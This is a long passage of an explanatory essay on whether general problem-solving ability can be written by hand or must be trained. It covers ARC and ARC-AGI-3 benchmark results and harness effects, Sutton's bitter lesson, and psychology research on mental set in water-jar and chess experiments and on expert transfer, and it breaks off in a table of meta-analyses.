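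Yudkowsky gives an example from the history of AI. If a burglar alarm goes off, there was probably a burglar, but news of a small earthquake makes a burglar less likely. Researchers designed dozens of special logics for this kind of reasoning, each with its own patches. Judea Pearl then handled the whole family of cases with one compact method, Bayesian networks, which represent how causes and effects change one another's probabilities. Before Pearl's work, this reasoning might have seemed to be a Type 2 problem in Marr's sense.

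The parable suggests that people's failure to find a rule is weak evidence that there is none, especially if few have tried or if they lacked the right mathematics. But this does not mean that every skill has a short rule.

One of the proposals Yudkowsky ridiculed has since worked. An expert in his parable suggests training neural networks to add without understanding how they do it, and GPT-J learned to add in much this way. Its makers knew arithmetic but did not use that knowledge to design its method. Yudkowsky's claim that clever ways around a missing insight somehow never work was too strong, but he was right that insight has advantages. A pocket calculator built on the rule for addition is exact and uses a tiny fraction of the computation, while GPT-J gets one in five two-digit sums wrong.

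### The legibility hypothesis

The legibility hypothesis extends the question from addition to intelligence as a whole. It holds that the human genome contains an algorithm for general intelligence, and that people can understand this algorithm well enough to rebuild it. Someone who thinks this very likely has reason to look for the principles of intelligence, while someone who thinks it very unlikely has reason to train large networks and let training find the algorithm.

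Its supporters can point out that people already write complex programs from first principles. The interpreter for the programming language Python, for example, takes up about a megabyte, and a single programmer wrote the first version. A large community of scientists might therefore work out the part of the genome that concerns intelligence.

The objection is that people wrote the Python interpreter so that they could understand it, while evolution selected genes for their effects on survival and reproduction, regardless of how easy they were to read. A better comparison would be a program picked at random from all programs of the same length, and people could probably understand very few of those. Even a short algorithm may depend on ideas that nobody has had yet. The hypothesis also concerns only the learner that the genome specifies, not the abilities of an educated adult.

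The studies of addition give each side some support. Training selected the small network for accuracy and small weights, not for being easy to understand, yet it learned a rule that fits on half a page. Parts of the larger models can also be understood, after a great deal of work. But Nanda and colleagues needed considerable manual effort to explain a one-layer network that does one task, and how GPT-J carries out its most important step is still a conjecture.

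Addition is also an unusually favourable case. The researchers knew the correct answer for every input, and they could recognise the waves in the network because mathematicians had worked out the trigonometric identities and the Fourier transform centuries earlier. Someone looking for the rule behind a network's ability to write a persuasive letter has no agreed definition of the right answer and no list of known methods to compare with what they find.

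## The ARC puzzles: hand-written search against trained models

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a harder test than addition. People have known the rule for addition for centuries, but each ARC puzzle has its own rule, which the solver has to work out from a few examples. Hand-written search programs and trained networks have competed on these puzzles since 2020, so their scores allow a fairly direct comparison between writing a problem solver and training one.

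### Intelligence as efficiency in learning

The ARC puzzles grew out of Chollet's objection, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), to judging machines by their skill at a task. A person who plays chess well has shown an ability to learn, because they had to learn the game. A chess program's skill may come from its programmers, or from more games than anyone could play in a lifetime, in which case it implies little about any other task. Chollet therefore defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into new skills, over a stated scope of tasks. A system gets more credit for tasks that differ more from what it has practised.

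Chollet expressed these quantities in terms of Kolmogorov complexity. Let S be the shortest program that does a task well enough. The system's priors are the share of S that the system contains before training. If S is 1,000 bits long and a 400-bit program could produce it from the untrained system, the priors are (1,000 − 400)/1,000, or 0.6. Experience is the information from training that is relevant to the task and new to the system. Generalisation difficulty is the share of S that is missing from the shortest program that does perfectly on the training examples. If it takes 250 bits to turn that program into S, the difficulty is 250/1,000, or 0.25.

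In one of his examples, a system learns that the point −0.75 on a line is a "no" and 0.15 is a "yes". The short program "yes if the number is above 0" gets both right, but the next point, −0.1, is a "yes". A longer program that stores the old points and copies the label of the nearest one would have labelled it correctly, because −0.1 is closer to 0.15 than to −0.75. The simplest summary of the past data left out information that later became useful.

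Nobody can measure intelligence directly on this scale, since no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Chollet proposed instead to hold the priors roughly constant by building a test that requires only a short, published list of them. He also argued that no mind is general without limit. People are good at finding a short route through a few points on a map, for example, but bad at finding the longest one. ARC therefore tests generality within a human range of tasks.

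### One puzzle and its program

The original ARC had 400 training puzzles and 600 evaluation puzzles, 200 of which Chollet kept secret. Each puzzle shows about three pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid. The answer has to be right in every cell. The puzzles assume knowledge of objects, purposeful movement, small numbers, and simple geometry such as symmetry and containment, but they don't require language.

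Here is a small puzzle of this type, with digits for colours and dots for the background.

```
          Example 1        Example 2      New grid

Before    . . . . 3 .      . . . 4 .      . 5 5 5
          2 . . . 3 .      . . . 4 .      . . . 5
          2 2 . . . .      . . . 4 4      6 . . .
          2 . . . . .      1 . . . .      6 6 . .

After     . 2              . 4            ?
          2 2              . 4
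          . 2              4 4
```

The rule is to cut out the object with the most cells and mirror it from left to right. As a program, it takes three lines:

```
objects = find_objects(grid)
largest = max(objects, key=count_cells)
answer  = mirror(crop(largest))
```

For the new grid, the answer is a row of three 5s above a row with a single 5 on the left.

A solver can find this program by trying combinations of operations and keeping those that reproduce the examples. A program that gives the object a half turn instead of mirroring it also fits the first example, but the second example rules it out. This method is Levin search with a library of ready-made operations, as Solomonoff proposed, except that people wrote the operations. With a library of 100 operations, there are 100 million sequences of four, so specifying one takes only about 27 bits.

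Whoever wrote the library has therefore already done much of the thinking. To write `find_objects`, for example, a programmer must decide whether cells that touch only at a corner belong to the same object and whether one object can have two colours. Chollet expected a solver to work roughly like this, and he thought writing a language of operations able to express every ARC solution was critical to progress towards general AI.

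### From a library of operations to trained models

The first contest, in 2020, drew 913 teams. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the winner solved about 20% of the secret puzzles by brute-force search over hand-written operations, and most solvers followed this design for the next three years. The foundation, which Chollet and the entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched in 2024, now runs the contests.

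In June 2024 the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had the language model GPT-4o write the candidate programs, roughly 8,000 in Python per puzzle. Ordinary code ran them on the examples, and the model revised the most promising ones. This solved about 50% of a set of public puzzles. Greenblatt still used generate-and-test, but he didn't have to supply a complete library of operations, because the model could write whatever operation a puzzle seemed to require.

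The team ARChitects won the 2024 contest with 53.5%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of the field, lists a higher score of 55.5% for the team MindsAI, which had not published its code. The breakthrough that year was test-time training, which trains a network further on each new puzzle before it answers. If a puzzle has three examples, a program can hide the output of one, have the network predict it from the other two, and adjust the network's weights according to the error. Doing this for each example, in all eight rotations and reflections of the grid, gives 24 exercises, and swapping colours gives many more. People supplied the knowledge that turning or recolouring a puzzle preserves its logic, but the network had to learn the puzzle's own rule.

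That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the foundation's hidden puzzles, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation. o3 is a language model that OpenAI trained to write out long reasoning before answering. Its training included public ARC puzzles, but OpenAI did not report giving it any library of grid operations. Chollet guessed that o3 was in effect searching through possible chains of reasoning, which would make its method a program search in ordinary language.

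The foundation released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in March 2025. Its puzzles combine several rules or steps, and people take about 300 seconds on average to solve one, compared with 30 seconds for the older puzzles. o3 solved only 3.0% of them in May. A team from Nvidia won that year's contest with 24%, using artificial puzzles and test-time training on a fairly small network. Contest entries must run on limited hardware, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of commercial models.

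Other researchers built what *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) calls refinement loops. A model proposes a solution, the system checks it against the examples, and the model uses the errors to try again. Johan Land reached 72.9% in February 2026 with a system that wrapped search around trained models. By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 95.0% for the company's new model of that name, a figure from OpenAI's own table.

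Practice may account for part of this rise. A laboratory can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and check the answers, and can then train the model on the successful reasoning. The foundation believes that something like this has happened, intentionally or not. When it tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on grids written as digits, the model's reasoning referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. Those are ARC's standard colours, but the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor the colour code. On Chollet's definition, skill gained from so much practice is weak evidence of intelligence.

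### Games without instructions

The foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 partly for this reason. It consists of small video games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player has at most five keys, an undo button and mouse clicks on cells, and nobody explains the controls or the goal. The foundation kept a game only if at least two of ten people completed it without having seen it before.

Scores depend on the number of actions. For each level, the foundation divides a typical human count by the player's count and squares the result. If people need 10 actions, a player who takes 20 gets 25% and one who takes 100 gets 1%. Later levels carry more weight than early ones.

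The rules of the released version of ARC-AGI-3 make blind search nearly worthless. A model's run ends once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level, and by then the level is worth at most about 4% of full credit. In the six-game preview, the number of actions only broke ties, and an entry such as the one described in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) could take up to 96,000 steps in a single game.

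When ARC-AGI-3 was released, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. According to Karten's *Continual Harness*, the record was still only 1.5% at the end of June. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's Standard harness, which is nearly the same for every company's model. With a second harness, the Provider Adapter, the same model scored 99.9%.

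### What the harness contributes

A language model retains nothing between requests, so the harness has to resend any earlier information the model needs. The Standard harness resends the notes the model wrote. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from earlier moves and shortens the record when it grows too long, a process called compaction.

OpenAI had tried these two settings on an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each turn. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the text passed 175,000 characters, enough for at most 42 pictures of the game at 4,096 cells each. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old material raised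 the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

For Astra, ARC Prize tested both harnesses at every setting for how much the model reasons.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the adapter with reasoning off scores 34 points higher than the Standard harness at maximum reasoning. It also corrects a widely reported comparison between Astra's 99.9% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, noting that the lower figure came from the Standard harness.

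The headline overstates how much the harness contributed to the result. The two features that the Provider Adapter adds manage the model's memory and don't include a strategy for the games or a list of likely goals. With much the same features, GPT-5.6 Sol reached only 38.3%, about 60 points below Astra at maximum effort. The two results come from different sets of games, and the foundation's documents are inconsistent about which set is harder. But ARC Prize treats a difference of up to 15 points between the sets as normal, so most of the gap must be due to the model.

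Still, the 37-point gap between Astra's best scores is real, and nobody can say exactly how much of it comes from the model and how much from the harness. Without its earlier reasoning, the model is like a chess player who forgets every plan after each move and has only a few notes. Restoring the plans would not improve the player's skill, but a strong player would gain more from them than a weak one. OpenAI also trained its models to work with retained reasoning, so the Standard harness tests them in conditions they were less prepared for.

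Other harnesses contain far more of the solution. The foundation published one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. *ARC-AGI-3* describes an experiment in which researchers who had seen three of the public games wrote harnesses for them, and the foundation then tested these on the rest of the public set. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0.0% with or without it. Like the knowledge that specialists gave DENDRAL for chemistry, the hand-written strategy helped only where it fit the problem.

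Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports criticism that Astra's record depended on heavy prompt optimisation and a proprietary harness that rivals cannot use. But "prompt optimisation" poorly describes retained reasoning and compaction, and rivals can build their own harnesses. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims that score for Claude Opus 5 with the company's own software. However, this is a vendor's claim, and outside teams normally have access only to the 25 public games, while the official 30.16% is for hidden games.

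Chollet's definition gives a better reason for caution. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. In that sense it learned the games more efficiently than people do. But the action count excludes everything the model learned before its first move, and Chollet advised against using such a test on systems with more built-in knowledge than people have. The best run also cost $18,817, or about $340 per game for 55 games, while the human testers earned about $13 per game before bonuses. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, because the games are closed and deterministic, unlike most of the world.

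### The bitter lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, published his essay "The Bitter Lesson" in 2019, the year ARC appeared. He looked back over seventy years of work on chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In each field, researchers had built their own understanding of the subject into their programs. This helped at first, but progress then levelled off, and simpler methods that could use ever more computation overtook these programs. Sutton named search and learning as two methods that keep improving with more computation. He wanted researchers to build in only the means of discovering things, not what people had already discovered.

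The ARC scores mostly support him. Chollet had thought a hand-written language of operations was critical, and the best attempt in 2020 solved a fifth of the puzzles. Recolouring the grids in 2024 and using refinement loops in 2025 each set a new record, but models trained with more computation later beat both.

The 2020 winner fits the lesson less well because its method was search. This kind of search uses extra computation very inefficiently. With a library of 100 operations, a hundred times more computation allows programs only one step longer. The later systems did better largely because training guided which candidates they tried first, and Levin search lacks this guidance.

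Sutton does not regard language models as a clear success for his lesson. In a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he granted that they use enormous computation, but said they also rely on a great deal of human knowledge in text. He said they learn to imitate what people would say, but have no goals in the world and get no correction from it. He expected systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. His objection concerns the same body of human writing that Hanson's side had stressed in the dispute with Yudkowsky.

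ARC-AGI-3 is a reasonable test of part of this. Astra began each hidden game without instructions and learned the rules by acting and observing the results, so a model that started from human text can learn from experience, at least for the length of a game. Its training also goes beyond imitation, since OpenAI has rewarded its models for correct results since o1, the predecessor of o3. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, this method works only where the model already knows enough about the subject and a program can check the answers exactly.

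The benchmark does not test the rest of Sutton's objection. The network's weights stay fixed while it plays, and it keeps what it learns only in its notes and retained reasoning. A person who has played fifty such games is probably better at the fifty-first, but the scores don't measure whether a model could improve this way over months.

### Roitblat's anthropogenic debt

Roitblat (2025), in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, argues that people do most of the problem solving that models get credit for. He calls this dependence on people "anthropogenic debt". He lists seventeen human contributions, including the training data, the number of layers, the choice of problems and the prompt. The only contribution he attributes to the machine is adjusting parameters by gradient descent, which reduces error step by step.

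Counting entries does not measure how much each contributes. A network has the same number of layers whether it is translating a letter or playing a maze game, so the layer count cannot contain the solution to the maze. The single entry on the machine's side also covers billions of numbers that nobody chose.

The more serious part of the argument is Roitblat's claim that people turn messy problems into well-structured ones and leave only simple computation to the machine. A well-structured problem comes with a test for the solution, the possible states and the moves, all of which GPS needed its users to supply.

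The claim that people do the difficult part fits the 2020 winner well, because people wrote its library of moves by hand. It fits later systems less and less well. Nobody gave o3 a set of grid operations, and in ARC-AGI-3 the model had to discover even the goal. If people had been doing the difficult part, scores should have fallen as people did less of it. Scores did drop with each new set of puzzles, but they rose afterwards. People still guarantee that every ARC-AGI-3 game has a goal, a handful of controls and an easy first level. Roitblat's examples, such as deciding whether to treat climate change as a problem of removing carbon or of emitting less, have no such guarantee.

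He also warns that success on a test does not show how it was achieved. Gemini's knowledge of the colour code and the harness that replays human moves both support this warning, which applies to every figure from the public games.

Roitblat's last barrier is insight. Suppose someone removes two opposite corners from a chessboard and asks whether 31 dominoes can cover the remaining 62 squares. Trying arrangements one by one would take a very long time. But each domino covers one black and one white square, and the missing corners are the same colour, so the dominoes cannot cover the board. Roitblat says current models cannot make this kind of switch between approaches unless their designers have built in both.

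Astra's performance in a maze game is at least partial evidence against him. ARC Prize ran the model in a research harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. Astra first wrote a program to find routes. When guards appeared, it wrote a second for combat and then a third to predict patrols' movements, and it compared those predictions with the patrols' observed movements. A small open model that plays by writing Python won ARC Prize's first milestone prize of 2026. These programs resemble the hand-written solvers of 2020, except that a trained network writes them during the game. However, extending a maze solver to handle patrols is a smaller step than noticing the colours of the squares, and the maze's designers had made sure there was a way through.

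## Water jars and chess masters: when expertise blocks a better solution

People also miss changes of approach like the one in the domino puzzle, sometimes because of their experience. In 1942 the psychologist Abraham Luchins published experiments in which a few minutes of practice with one method kept most people from noticing a much easier one. Psychologists call this tendency a mental set or, in German, *Einstellung*. This matters for general problem-solving ability because people are the usual example of general problem solvers, and they get most of their skill by learning. If learning one method makes others harder to find, a learner may lose some generality as it gains competence.

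### The water-jar experiments

Luchins asked people to measure out an exact amount of water with three unmarked jars. In one problem the jars held 21, 127 and 3 units, and the goal was 100. The solution is to fill the largest jar, pour from it to fill the 21-unit jar, which leaves 106, and then fill the 3-unit jar from it twice. If A, B and C are the jar sizes in the order given, the method is B − A − 2C, and it solved five practice problems in a row.

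The same method also worked on the next two problems, but each had a much shorter solution. The problem after those could be solved only by the short method. It was called the extinction problem because it was meant to break the habit. Two more problems followed that could be solved by either method.

| Problem | A | B | C | Goal | Result of B − A − 2C | Shorter solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
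| practice | 21 | 127 | 3 | 100 | 100 | none |
| two solutions | 23 | 49 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 23 − 3 |
| two solutions | 15 | 39 | 3 | 18 | 18 | 15 + 3 |
| extinction | 28 | 76 | 3 | 25 | 42 | 28 − 3 |
| two solutions | 18 | 48 | 4 | 22 | 22 | 18 + 4 |
| two solutions | 14 | 36 | 8 | 6 | 6 | 14 − 8 |

Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?*, report that over 80% of Luchins's participants kept using the long method on the first two problems that also had a shorter solution, and that 64% failed the extinction problem, which could be solved by subtracting 3 from 28. In a control group that started with the two-solution problems, only 5% failed it. Everyone in the practised group could do the subtraction, so the practice must have caused most of the failures.

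Luchins also had some participants write "Don't be blind" on their papers after the sixth problem, and over half of them then used the simplest solutions. Pressure had the opposite effect. When Luchins told schoolchildren that the test was timed and would count towards their grades, only 3 of 98 solved the extinction problem, whereas about 42% solved it under calmer conditions.

Shulman (1951), in *On Some Factors Influencing Mechanization in Problem Solving*, doubted that keeping to the long method was always a mistake, since a practised person needs only a few seconds for it and might take longer to look for a shorter one. This is a fair defence of people who used the long method to get 20 from jars of 23, 49 and 3, but it does not apply to the extinction problem, where the long method gives the wrong amount.

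Shulman had also tried a task in which the long way clearly took more effort. Ten hungry rats learned to run up a short, direct path to food. He then used a harness to make each rat take a long zigzag path about fifty times. Once he removed the harness, the rats took the zigzag path far more often than before, although the short one was still open.

Luchins believed that practice beyond the first problem made no difference, but he never tested this systematically. Crooks and McNeil (2009), in *Increased Practice with "Set" Problems Hinders Performance on the Water Jar Task*, gave 81 students between 0 and 40 practice problems and found that he was wrong.

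| Number of practice problems | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used the short method on both problems before the extinction problem | 76% | 22% | 27% | 0% | 12% | 7% |
| Solved the extinction problem | 95% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 75% | 43% |
| Used the short method on both problems after it | 95% | 89% | 73% | 60% | 38% | 29% |

A single practice problem made most students miss the short method. But everyone who had five or ten practice problems still solved the extinction problem, which most of Luchins's participants had failed after five. Each group had only about 13 students, so the percentages are rough. Still, the difference suggests that it is much easier to keep people from looking for a better method than to make them unable to abandon a failing one, which depends a good deal on the people and the conditions.

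Some theories of skill predict that flexibility returns with enough practice, because a method that has become automatic leaves attention free for other things. Crooks and McNeil saw no sign of this. With more practice, the students became faster but less flexible. Those given one practice problem took 32 seconds to solve it, while those given forty took 18 seconds on the last one. Forty problems, however, are very little practice compared with the years it takes to become an expert.

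### The smothered mate

Chess allows a better test of real expertise because players have numerical ratings based on their results. The average rating is 1500, with a standard deviation of 200. *The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* describes how Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet used these ratings to measure how much a mental set impairs players' performance.

In one experiment, strong chess players looked for the quickest checkmate in a position. The position contained a smothered mate, in which a knight attacks a king that its own pieces have hemmed in. All good players know this pattern, and here it took five moves. A less familiar mate took three. The players thought aloud, and all of them quickly found the smothered mate and then said they were looking for something shorter. Thinking aloud probably did not distort the results, since Blech, Gaschler and Bilalić found in *Why do people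 fail to see simple solutions?* (2020) that it did not change the size of the effect with water jars.

Players who missed the shorter mate then saw a second position, in which the researchers had moved one piece so that the smothered mate no longer worked. Weaker players saw only this second position.

| Players | Standard deviations above average | Found the three-move mate with the smothered mate available | Found it with the smothered mate removed |
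|---|---|---|---|
| International Masters | 5 | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 4 | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate Masters | 3 | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | 2 | – | 63% |
| Class B | 1 | – | 13% |
| Class C | 0 | – | 0% |

With the familiar mate on the board, International Masters did about as well as Class A players did without it, Masters about as well as Class B players, and Candidate Masters about as well as average players. In each case the familiar idea lowered the stronger players' performance by about three standard deviations, or 600 rating points. A player has almost no chance of losing to someone that much weaker. The results were similar in other positions, where players had to find the best move instead of the fastest mate.

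The effect also persisted when the smothered mate was no longer possible. Players who had first seen the smothered mate took 78 seconds on average to find the shorter mate in the second position, while equally strong players who started with that position took 37.

To find out why the players missed the shorter mate, the researchers recorded the eye movements of new groups of Candidate Masters. Again, no one in the first group found the shorter mate and everyone in the second did. The players in the first group said they were searching for alternatives, but they kept looking at the squares that mattered for the smothered mate and spent little time on those needed for the shorter one. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that recognising a familiar situation directs attention to whatever fits the familiar solution. The player then notices mostly evidence for the first idea and mistakes this for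 an open search.

Practice can also replace one fixation with another. Bilalić and colleagues describe a 1990 experiment by Pertti Saariluoma in which chess players solved four positions by smothered mate, then saw a fifth that also had two shorter solutions. Ten of the twelve players missed both. Half of the players then practised one of the shorter solutions and half practised the other. When they saw the position again, they found the solution they had practised and missed the other.

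### When the first idea fails

A familiar method is most likely to block a better one when it works well enough. Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, gave 17 experts and 17 novices four positions that seemed to contain a familiar checkmate in one corner, but an enemy piece prevented the mate in all four. The tempting move was still good in one position, although a better move existed elsewhere on the board, and it was a blunder in the other three.

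Eight of the experts and eight of the novices chose the tempting move when it was good. No expert chose it when it was a blunder, and most novices avoided it too. The players who settled for the good move kept looking at that corner throughout, while the experts who found the best move gradually looked elsewhere. Sheridan and Reingold suggest that players keep searching when the tempting move is a blunder because they work out its consequences and see that it loses, but have no such reason to keep searching when the move is good.

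The comparison uses one position with a good move and three with blunders, so other differences between the positions may have contributed to the result. Interviews showed that two of the eight experts and four of the eight novices wrongly believed the good move gave checkmate. These players miscalculated, which is a different failure from not looking further after finding a good answer. Even so, the result agrees with the water-jar studies, in which far more people missed a shortcut while the old method still worked than failed to solve the problem once it stopped working.

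The habit of attention that causes these errors is also a large part of what makes experts good. In *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information* (Sheridan and Reingold, 2014), experts and novices looked for the best move in pairs of chess positions that differed by a single piece. Replacing a bishop with a knight moved the relevant part of the board from one side to the other. Experts spent more time on the relevant part from their first few glances, while novices did so only later. Experts found the best move in 93% of trials and novices in 52%. An expert who gave every square equal attention would avoid some of these errors but lose most of this advantage.

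### Are the best experts the most rigid?

International Masters did best on the smothered mate problem and Candidate Masters did worst, so skill does not simply make people rigid. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the inflexibility of experts is partly real, but becomes "more of a myth" as expertise grows. Their explanation is that players learn with experience to recognise thousands of groups of pieces and link them to suitable moves, and that stronger players make finer distinctions between similar positions and have more alternatives to draw on.

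But the ratings complicate this conclusion, because the familiar mate lowered all three groups' performance by about the same amount of skill, measured in standard deviations. International Masters may have found the shorter mate more often simply because they started with more skill. Either way, the results don't support the idea that a weaker player would have seen the board more freshly, since average players never found the three-move mate, even with the distraction removed.

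The 2013 experiment counts somewhat against the claim that expertise protects people, since equal numbers of experts and novices chose the tempting good move. But the experts' ratings ranged widely, from 1876 to 2580, and a group of 17 is too small to show whether the strongest of them did better.

### Moving to another subject

Psychologists also call experts inflexible when they struggle with a task related to their subject but outside it. This is a problem of transfer, the effect of learning one task on performance at another. Transfer is negative when the earlier learning worsens that performance.

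In 1998 Jennifer Wiley tested how knowledge of baseball affects people's ability to solve word puzzles. Each puzzle gave three words, and the solver had to find a fourth that goes with all of them. For "plate, broken, shot", the answer is "glass". A baseball fan will think first of "home", because home plate is part of the field. "Home" also goes with "broken", but not with "shot". People who knew a lot about baseball solved fewer of these misleading puzzles than people who knew little. They did worse even when Wiley warned them that their knowledge would mislead them.

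Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg changed the rules of bridge and asked people to play the new version against a computer. Changes to the structure of the game, such as who leads the next round of cards, disrupted experts more than novices, although the experts still played better overall. Trinh (2019), in *Overcoming the Shadow of Expertise*, describes three experiments in which a new rule interfered with experienced tax practitioners' reasoning and reduced their performance, while students learned it quickly and improved.

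In 1995 Heiko Hecht and Dennis Proffitt reported that waitresses and bartenders were worse than other people at judging the angle of the water's surface in a tilted glass. But a more controlled study two years later found that people with more experience handling liquids did better.

Bilalić and colleagues object that such studies do not show experts failing in their own field. A bridge champion is not yet an expert in a game with different rules, and knowing about baseball does not make anyone an expert in word puzzles. They are right about where the failures occur, but this matters less for general problem-solving ability, which includes coping with problems outside one's training. The chess results show that a familiar idea can keep solvers from seeing a better one even in a subject they have mastered, and Wiley's results show that knowledge can also mislead people where it does not apply.

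In 2010 the management researcher Erik Dane proposed an explanation, cognitive entrenchment, that covers both cases. As Trinh summarises it, an expert's knowledge becomes larger, more detailed and more closely connected over time, and constant use makes it more stable. Revising one part then means revising many others, so the expert tends to leave the whole as it is. Dane suggested that experts could counter this by working in a part of their field that keeps changing, or by giving more attention to matters outside it. In 2019 Trinh knew of no study that had tested either remedy.

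Trinh also points out that entrenchment does not explain why equally experienced people differ so much in flexibility. One reason may be pressure to look competent, which makes experts avoid the mistakes that come with trying something new. In Trinh's survey of healthcare professionals, this pressure partly accounted for inflexibility. Among people who described themselves as humble, others saw those with more expertise as more flexible, though such a small survey cannot show that humility was the cause.

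### Routine and adaptive experts

In 1986, the Japanese psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki distinguished routine experts from adaptive experts. Routine experts carry out familiar procedures quickly and accurately but have trouble when conditions change. Adaptive experts also understand why the procedures work, so they can modify them or invent new ones. Hatano had studied abacus masters, who learn to calculate with an imagined abacus. They could remember about fifteen digits after hearing them once, but their memory for letters or the names of fruits was ordinary. Similarly, a cook who knows only recipes has trouble when an ingredient is missing, while a cook who knows what the ingredient does can look for a substitute.

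Hatano and Inagaki thought people were more likely to become adaptive if their work varied, if little depended on immediate success, and if those around them valued understanding. In 2002 Susan Barnett and Barbara Koslowski found some evidence that variety helps. They gave restaurant managers and business consultants unfamiliar problems about running a restaurant. The consultants had worked with many kinds of business but had no experience of restaurants, yet they did better and reasoned more about causes. But the two groups had chosen different careers, so the consultants may have been better at such reasoning before they became consultants.

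Variety can help even over a short period. Fifty-six college students worked through seven puzzles that each required using an object in an unusual way. They did moderately better on the second half, although the object and its use were different each time. Unlike Luchins's participants, who practised repeating a single formula, these students practised abandoning an object's usual use.

### Teaching people a general method

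If understanding and variety make people more flexible, someone might be able to write down a general method for solving problems and teach it. The best-known attempt is George Polya's *How to Solve It* (1945). Polya divided problem solving into four stages: understand the problem, devise a plan, carry it out and look back at the result. For the second stage he offered heuristics, such as drawing a figure, working backwards from the goal, or first solving a simpler problem of the same type.

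Suppose a student has to find the sum of the first n odd numbers. Trying small cases gives 1, then 1 + 3 = 4, then 1 + 3 + 5 = 9. These are the squares of 1, 2 and 3, so the student can guess that the answer is n² and look for a proof.

By the late 1970s, teachers had tried Polya's advice in many classrooms with disappointing results. The mathematician Alan Schoenfeld found that the advice was too general to use. "Try a special case", for instance, covers several different strategies. For a formula that contains a whole number n, it means trying 1, 2, 3 and 4 and looking for a pattern. For a question about polynomials, it means choosing ones that are easy to factor, and for a question about triangles, it may mean assuming two equal sides. Students who can use one of these strategies cannot necessarily use the others.

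Schoenfeld found that the heuristics did help when he taught these specific versions one at a time, with practice. In a 1979 experiment, seven university students worked on the same problems and saw the same solutions, but only some learned to name and use the five strategies involved. Those students improved more than the others.

Knowing the strategies was not enough either. Schoenfeld recorded pairs of students working on unfamiliar problems and found that in about 60% of attempts they quickly chose an approach and kept to it even when it was not working. In his courses he walked around the room asking students what they were doing, why, and how it would help. By the end, fewer than 20% of attempts followed that pattern. This is some of the best evidence that teaching can weaken a mental set. But the students had a skilled teacher who chose the problems, and they were taught and tested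 only in mathematics, so the results do not show that they would be any better at arguing a legal case or repairing an engine.

### Sweller's objection

The psychologist John Sweller thinks teaching general methods is largely a waste of time. *Metacognition and self-regulated learning in manipulative robotic problem-solving task* (Romero and Kalmpourtzis, 2025) cites his work for the view that strategies not tied to any subject are hard to learn, and that people should learn to solve problems within specific tasks.

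Sweller's argument starts from experiments in which people solved problems without learning anything from them. In one task, participants had to turn one number into another using only two operations, multiplying by 3 and subtracting 69. To turn 31 into 3, for example, a person multiplies to get 93, subtracts to get 24, multiplies to get 72, and subtracts to get 3. The solution to every problem was to alternate the two operations in this way. Most people solved the problems, but few noticed the pattern.

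Sweller argues that the solvers were using means-ends analysis, the method of GPS, and that constantly comparing the present number with the goal left them little attention for noticing which sequences of moves worked. In later experiments, students who studied worked examples in algebra learned faster than students who solved the same problems themselves, and made fewer errors on similar problems. But the advantage did not extend to problems with a different structure, so worked examples do not produce general ability either.

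In 2010 Sweller, Richard Clark and Paul Kirschner argued that half a century of research had produced no body of controlled experiments showing that general strategies help people solve problems unlike those they practised. Schoenfeld's work only partly answers this, because his more successful strategies were specific to mathematics. But his students also learned to monitor their own progress, which is harder for Sweller to dismiss because asking whether an approach is working is not specific to mathematics. Romero and Kalmpourtzis also accept that problem solving depends on the subject, but they count planning, monitoring and evaluation as skills that apply to any task.

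### Chess lessons, music lessons and far transfer

Many schools teach chess or music partly in the hope of improving children's thinking in general. This would be far transfer, an improvement in tasks that have little in common with the training. Near transfer is an improvement in similar tasks. Giovanni Sala, Fernand Gobet (who co-wrote the smothered mate studies) and their colleagues have combined the results of many such programmes in meta-analyses, which estimate an overall effect from separate studies.

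They report a measure called g, the difference between the trained and untrained groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. A g of 0 means training made no difference, and a g of 0.34 means the average trained child does better than about 63% of untrained children.

| Meta-analysis | Training | Overall far transfer (g) | Estimate from the better evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
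| Sala and Gobet (2016) | chess | 0.34 | almost no studies with an active control group |
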